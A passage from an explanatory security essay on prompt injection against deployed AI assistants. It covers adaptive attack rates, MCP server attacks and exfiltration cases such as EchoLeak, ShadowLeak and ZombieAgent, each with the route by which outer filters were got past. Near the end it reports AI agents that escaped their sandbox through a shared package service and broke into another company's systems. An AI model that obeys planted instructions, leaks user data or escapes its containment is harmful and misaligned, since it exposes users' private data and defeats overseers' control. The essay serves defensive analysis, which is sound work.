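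That is less reassuring than it looks, because an average over many deployments is not the rate for any one of them. Suppose one shop in ten has a weakness that each attempt exploits 5 per cent of the time, and the other nine have none. The average rate is again 0.5 per cent. After 100 attempts on each shop, the expected number of shops successfully attacked is about one, not the four or so that the formula predicts. But the shop with the weakness has a 99.4 per cent chance of being successfully attacked, and a shop that knows only the average can't tell whether it has the weakness.

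Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker's later attempts are better than the early ones. The Gray Swan benchmark doesn't capture this because it uses finished attacks, so the fifteenth attempt gains nothing from the first fourteen. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, their attacking model failed at first. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, then quickly refined them into one that fully worked. An estimate of p from the early attempts would have been near zero.

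### One payload, many customers

An attacker can rent access to the same model, build an imitation of the shop's assistant and practise on that as often as necessary, without any of the failures appearing in the shop's logs. They don't need to know which model the shop uses either, because the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 carried over well to other models.

The published rates are mostly averages over many attacks, most of which fail, whereas the attacker will send the one that worked. Suppose they make 500 attempts on their imitation of the shop's assistant and find a text that succeeds half the time. They put it in the compromised lookup, which the real assistant calls for 1,000 customers the next day. About 500 of those customers lose their purchase histories, while an average rate of 0.5 per cent would have suggested five. Half may be too high, because the imitation won't match the real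 assistant exactly and even successful attacks don't always work twice, but it would have to be a hundred times too high for the average rate to be a fair guide.

Attackers do face obstacles that these tests often remove. Someone who leaves a gift message may never learn what the assistant did with it, although a stolen purchase history arriving by email is feedback enough. Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. If the shop notices each failed attempt with probability d, and shuts the attacker out for good when it does, then with independent attempts:

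P(success before detection) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a p = 0.5 per cent chance of success and the shop has a d = 5 per cent chance of noticing each failure and stopping the attacker, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9 per cent, even with unlimited time. If the shop notices only one failure in 200, that chance rises to about 50 per cent. Detection can therefore greatly reduce the risk for a model that already resists most attempts. But models often ignore a planted instruction without mentioning it, so other software would have to detect many of the failures, and it can't detect attempts rehearsed on somebody else's machine.

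The provider may also update the model, which can stop a payload from working, but updates don't always make a model more robust. According to the blog cozypet, Anthropic's documentation described Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including prompt injection.

### What evidence would amount to containment

Cryptography shows that a small probability can sometimes serve as a security boundary. An attacker can always guess at a 128-bit key, but each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, and even a billion billion guesses leave the chance of success negligible. That number is trustworthy because, as far as anyone knows, no cleverer strategy against a well-designed system does meaningfully better. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rest on a computation beyond current technology, but not defences that a few days on ordinary hardware can overcome.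 A model's 0.5 per cent attack success rate has no such backing, and anybody can easily manage a median of 37 queries.

To call a measured attack success rate containment, a developer would need reason to believe that it holds for every possible text, and testing alone can't provide that. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A system's design can provide such a reason. The researchers left out agents that settle their plan before reading any outside text, because the attack was then guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That guarantee covers every possible wording of the attack, so tests only have to check that the software works as designed. The guarantee doesn't cover false data that the plan later uses.

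Tests of the model itself can support only an estimate of risk for one assistant over a limited period. The shop would want attackers who know its defences to try its actual assistant, with the real tools connected, more times than it expects to be attacked. It would want the result for its weakest task as well as the average, and a new test whenever the model changed. Even so, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent attempts without a success. PYMNTS describes a 1 per cent success rate in Anthropic's adaptive testing as a meaningful risk. At 1,000 lookups a day, that rate would mean ten successes a day.

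## What deployed assistants rely on besides the model

The software around the model determines whether ten orders the model obeys each day lead to ten stolen purchase histories. The shop's customer uses the model only through a host application, which adds its own standing instructions, controls how outside text is packaged, and may block what the model tries to do.

### One model in several host applications

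In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a malicious MCP server for each of twelve kinds of attack. They tested ten of the servers on combinations of five models and three host applications: Anthropic's chat application Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a simple application the researchers built with the fast-agent framework. For each combination, they ran every tested attack in 15 fresh conversations.

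Besides tools, an MCP server can offer resources (data such as files) and prompts (ready-made requests for the user to pick). The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for four of the possible sources of attack.

| Model and host application | Tool description | Tool output | Resource | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in fast-agent | 100 | 100 | 13.3 | 0 |
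| GPT-4o in Cursor | 0 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o in fast-agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude Desktop passes resources and prompts to the model as text files, while fast-agent puts them straight into the user's message. Further tests confirmed that this packaging changed how the model interpreted the planted text. Sonnet 4 resisted the attack far better when it was in the user's message, although that position might be expected to give it more authority. Mishra and colleagues' attacks also worked more often as retrieved documents than as chat messages.

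For GPT-4o, the difference came mainly from the system message. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system message, the success rate of poisoned tool descriptions fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent. But the three other models they ran in Cursor still followed such descriptions at least 93 per cent of the time, so a system message that protects one model may do almost nothing for another.

The attack through tool output succeeded in every case tested. The host applications passed on the tool's response unfiltered, and every model relayed the malicious content to the user. The test used a single sample attack on models that now have successors, so the result doesn't show that every corrupted lookup would succeed. Because the attack always worked, the test also couldn't show whether the choice of host application matters for tool responses.

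Later evidence suggests that the software around a model can stop some attacks that the model alone does not. In *INFUSE*, most of the attacks that had worked through a bare command line failed in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Claude Opus 5's record also depends partly on protective software. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in Anthropic's tests attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without Auto Mode, and that only the combination of model and software brought the rate to zero. Without Auto Mode, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93 per cent. A shop that built its own application on Opus 5 would not get the zero rate. Even with Auto Mode, that rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and Rehberger has succeeded in attacking Auto Mode.

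### Leaks from Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by emailing the employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about their work and Copilot's search retrieved it along with internal documents. The model then followed the email's instruction to put confidential details into a web address in its answer and not mention the email.

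Three outer controls then failed. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions let the email through because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise the link format the attacker had used. The employee's software then tried to load the link as an image, without a click. A list of approved domains should have blocked that, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and this service delivered the data to the attacker.

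Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes such links and images from outside content, and that the patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's outside communications. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and knew of no attacks on customers. The US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

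Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but researchers demonstrated the theft and no customer is known to have suffered it. "First" also needs some qualification because *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan, three American universities and Embrace The Red, describes a 2024 demonstration in which Copilot leaked emails through a link. The victim had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

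ChatGPT's deep research agent had a similar flaw. It writes reports from many sources, which may include the user's Gmail account. The security company Radware sent an email with instructions in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that the agent followed them, collected sensitive data from the inbox and sent it to the attacker by opening a web address that contained the data. The request left from OpenAI's cloud, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it. The attack worked every time in Radware's tests, although OpenAI reports a 50 per cent success rate for a 2025 email attack aimed at a deep research request.

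Radware reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Under the new rule, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a Radware researcher then bypassed the rule with an attack called ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, and the agent leaked the data one character at a time through its choice of which address to open, which the rule did not restrict.

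ZombieAgent also defeated a second control, which normally stops ChatGPT from using its memory of the user in a chat connected to outside applications. SecurityWeek reports that a shared file could plant rules in that memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and carry out the email's instructions whenever the user sent a message. An attack through one tool response could therefore outlast the conversation it arrived in.

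Claude Code asked developers for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown domains, but Anthropic had mistakenly let one common network command run without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2025 attack that exploited this mistake. An instruction hidden in a code file got the assistant to read secret keys and send them out with that command.

In all these attacks, the model obeyed text it should have ignored, and the data escaped because an outer control also had a gap. The 2026 product cases include failures with a different cause. Choi and colleagues misled Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with forged records that contained no instructions for the model to ignore.

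### What each outer layer can guarantee

An input classifier can't guarantee that it will catch an attack, because it estimates from the wording whether a text is one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, since recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context. Scanners that inspect a server before anyone installs it have the same difficulty with text. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each kind of attack, and ran two scanners on them. mcp-scan flagged four of the 120. AI-Infra-Guard caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten that attacked through tool output. A scanner like AI-Infra-Guard would help somewhat against a dishonest email server like the one in the Postmark case, but much less against a corrupted lookup.

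Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They found that these applications ask for confirmation before each tool call by default, but let users turn the prompts off. Users can also approve a prompt without reviewing the call, and the applications run whatever tool the model names without a check of their own. This leaves a gap, because the maintainers who rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report had said that the host application was responsible for reviewing tool calls.

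Permissions can give a guarantee, since an assistant can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Anthropic called them the first line of defence when it introduced its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in 2025. Users choose which websites the agent may access, and the agent asks before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. But a permission covers a tool or a site whatever the purpose, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from putting a false address in an email to the warehouse.

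Restricting outbound connections protects secrets even after the model has followed an attacker's instructions. Allowing only reputable sites is not enough, because a trusted site may forward visitors elsewhere, which is close to what the Teams service did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check. A separate program, with no access to anybody's conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. Before ChatGPT opens an address by itself, the software checks whether that exact address is in the record. If it is, the address existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data. If not, the software directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

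OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak user data through the web address itself. The page at that address may still mislead the model. "Guarantee" is also a little strong, because OpenAI reasons that a public address is "much less likely" to hold private data, and a choice between several public addresses could in principle still convey information.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes further. It switches off certain tools by a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*. Tech Digest reports that the mode also limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's systems. This closes the route ShadowLeak used, but a false statement on a stored page would still reach the model.

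### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach lets the model read hostile text but prevents that text from determining what the assistant does next. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, the model writes a plan, and an ordinary program carries it out, checking each step against a policy. For the late parcel, the plan might be to look up the order and email its status to the address on the customer's account. If the plan is complete before the lookup returns its result, an instruction planted in that result can't add a second email.

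Information flow control reaches a similar end by labelling data. Microsoft has built a system of this kind, FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as a way to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. The host application labels the lookup's reply as untrusted, and the label follows the data. A policy might then forbid any value with that label from becoming the recipient of an email. The difficulty arises inside the model, which mixes everything it reads. Nobody can yet say reliably which input produced which part of the output, so according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* the only safe assumption is that the output inherits every label:

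labels(output) = labels(input₁) ∪ labels(input₂) ∪ … ∪ labels(inputₙ)

After one lookup, everything the assistant writes counts as untrusted, including the email the customer asked for. The developer then has to define exceptions, such as allowing an untrusted delivery date in the body of an email but not an untrusted address in the recipient field. Each exception makes the assistant somewhat more useful, but an attacker can also exploit it.

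Strict tracking can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an assistant completes. The design that stopped all of Choi and colleagues' forged records completed fewer than half as many as the undefended agent. Fixing the plan in advance did little against those records, because it stops the attacker from adding steps but not from supplying a false value for a planned one. A fixed plan also works badly when the assistant has to change its plan because of something it read, for example when the lookup returns a legitimate request for a missing flat number.

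### Training as one layer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to resist injection and put other defences around them. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In its 2026 article on agent design, OpenAI argues for layered defences by comparing the assistant to a member of a customer support team. A company trains its staff to spot fraud but expects some to be fooled, so it also caps the refunds they can give. OpenAI writes that most attacks on ChatGPT try to extract secrets from the conversation, and that most of those it knows of fail because the trained model refuses. Its address check is meant to stop the ones the model doesn't refuse.

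This makes a good case for training. The model is the only layer that can interpret the task, so it can refuse an odd request that no rule covers. Each refusal also means one fewer warning for the user. Still, "most cases we're aware of" excludes attacks that nobody noticed, and attacks of this type are designed to go unnoticed.

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to build in the same resistance, exposing Claude to injections in simulated web content and rewarding it for identifying them and refusing to comply. But in an account of how it secures its agents, Anthropic says it has put the most engineering effort into containment, which aims to limit what an agent can do, whatever it tries, by means such as sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic. PYMNTS reports that Google uses automated systems to detect and respond to threats in real time, as part of a layered approach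 like those of its competitors.

### The model as a suspect component

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a less hopeful view of training in December 2025, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so that nothing typed into the form can become one. David C argues that a language model can't have an equivalent, because it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token.

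David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders will always be able to trick it into using its privileges for them, so the remedy is to reduce those privileges. He endorses a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could do only what a stranger could do while it was reading that stranger's gift message, so it couldn't email purchase histories. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

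The premise goes further than the evidence supports, since Yu and colleagues could detect a distinction between instructions and data inside even small models. But an attacker's wording can shift that distinction, whereas no wording in a web form can affect a parameterised query, so the advice is sounder than the explanation for it. The example also shows the advice's drawback. Almost any order might include a gift message, and the assistant would have to give up its email tool just when the customer wanted an update by email.

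*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* turns the same distrust into a design principle, arguing that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program and assume nothing about how it will behave. A reference monitor, a program placed between the model and everything it can affect, checks each requested action against a written policy before the action happens. No action can be allowed to bypass it. The researchers applied this principle to eleven past attacks on real products, including the 2024 Copilot leak, and found that in each one information flowed somewhere that a sound policy would have forbidden. They did not build defended versions of the products to test whether the attacks would fail.

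They conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Their evidence is the record of attacks on trained defences, including the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. They also argue, independently of success rates, that plain language often leaves unclear what a user has authorised, so a system that relies on the model's interpretation has no fixed rule to check it against.

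Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They base it on 52 incidents involving AI systems, judging which outer control could have prevented or reduced the harm in each. In their leading examples, they write, the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive". A list of incidents can't support such a broad claim, because it leaves out every attack that training stopped. Their more useful proposal is that the host application should require evidence that a program can verify without trusting the model before it accepts that a task is complete. For example, the shop could require a record from the payment company before the assistant tells a customer that her payment failed. Only two of the twelve agent systems they examined documented anything comparable.

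### Three replies to the systems view

A program outside the model can enforce "send only to the account address", but not "do not share anything sensitive", because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. The systems researchers accept this limit. Somebody has to translate the user's wishes into a formal policy, and existing tools usually use another language model for this, with no guarantee that it gets the policy right. A second model that judges each action has the same weakness as the first, since an attacker can write text aimed at both. A monitor also won't stop an approved action that the assistant takes because of false data.

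The controls also make assistants less useful, which is probably why the strictest ones are optional. OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode to "higher-risk users" and leaves everybody else with live browsing. The shop loses very little by restricting its email tool to the customer's own address. But people use a general assistant because it can visit any site and write to anyone, so an equally tight policy would remove much of its usefulness.

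The third reply is that controls outside the model fail too. Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have been in containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment with no outside attacker directing them, while some of the model's safeguards were switched off. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents used to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

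The researchers answer that the boundary was faulty because the package service could make unchecked requests. They are right, but any failure could be excused this way afterwards, since a leak always means that some path lacked a check. They also concede that such boundaries are hard to build and test when they depend on large, general-purpose services. A shop that buys a commercial assistant cannot inspect those services.

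The greater advantage of safeguards outside the model is that narrowing the set of permitted actions can't allow a previously forbidden one, provided the policy and its enforcement otherwise stay the same. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, and newer versions in some model families have proved easier to hijack. However, a restriction can still leave other routes open, as ZombieAgent showed. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but the attacker found a route that didn't require it to add any.
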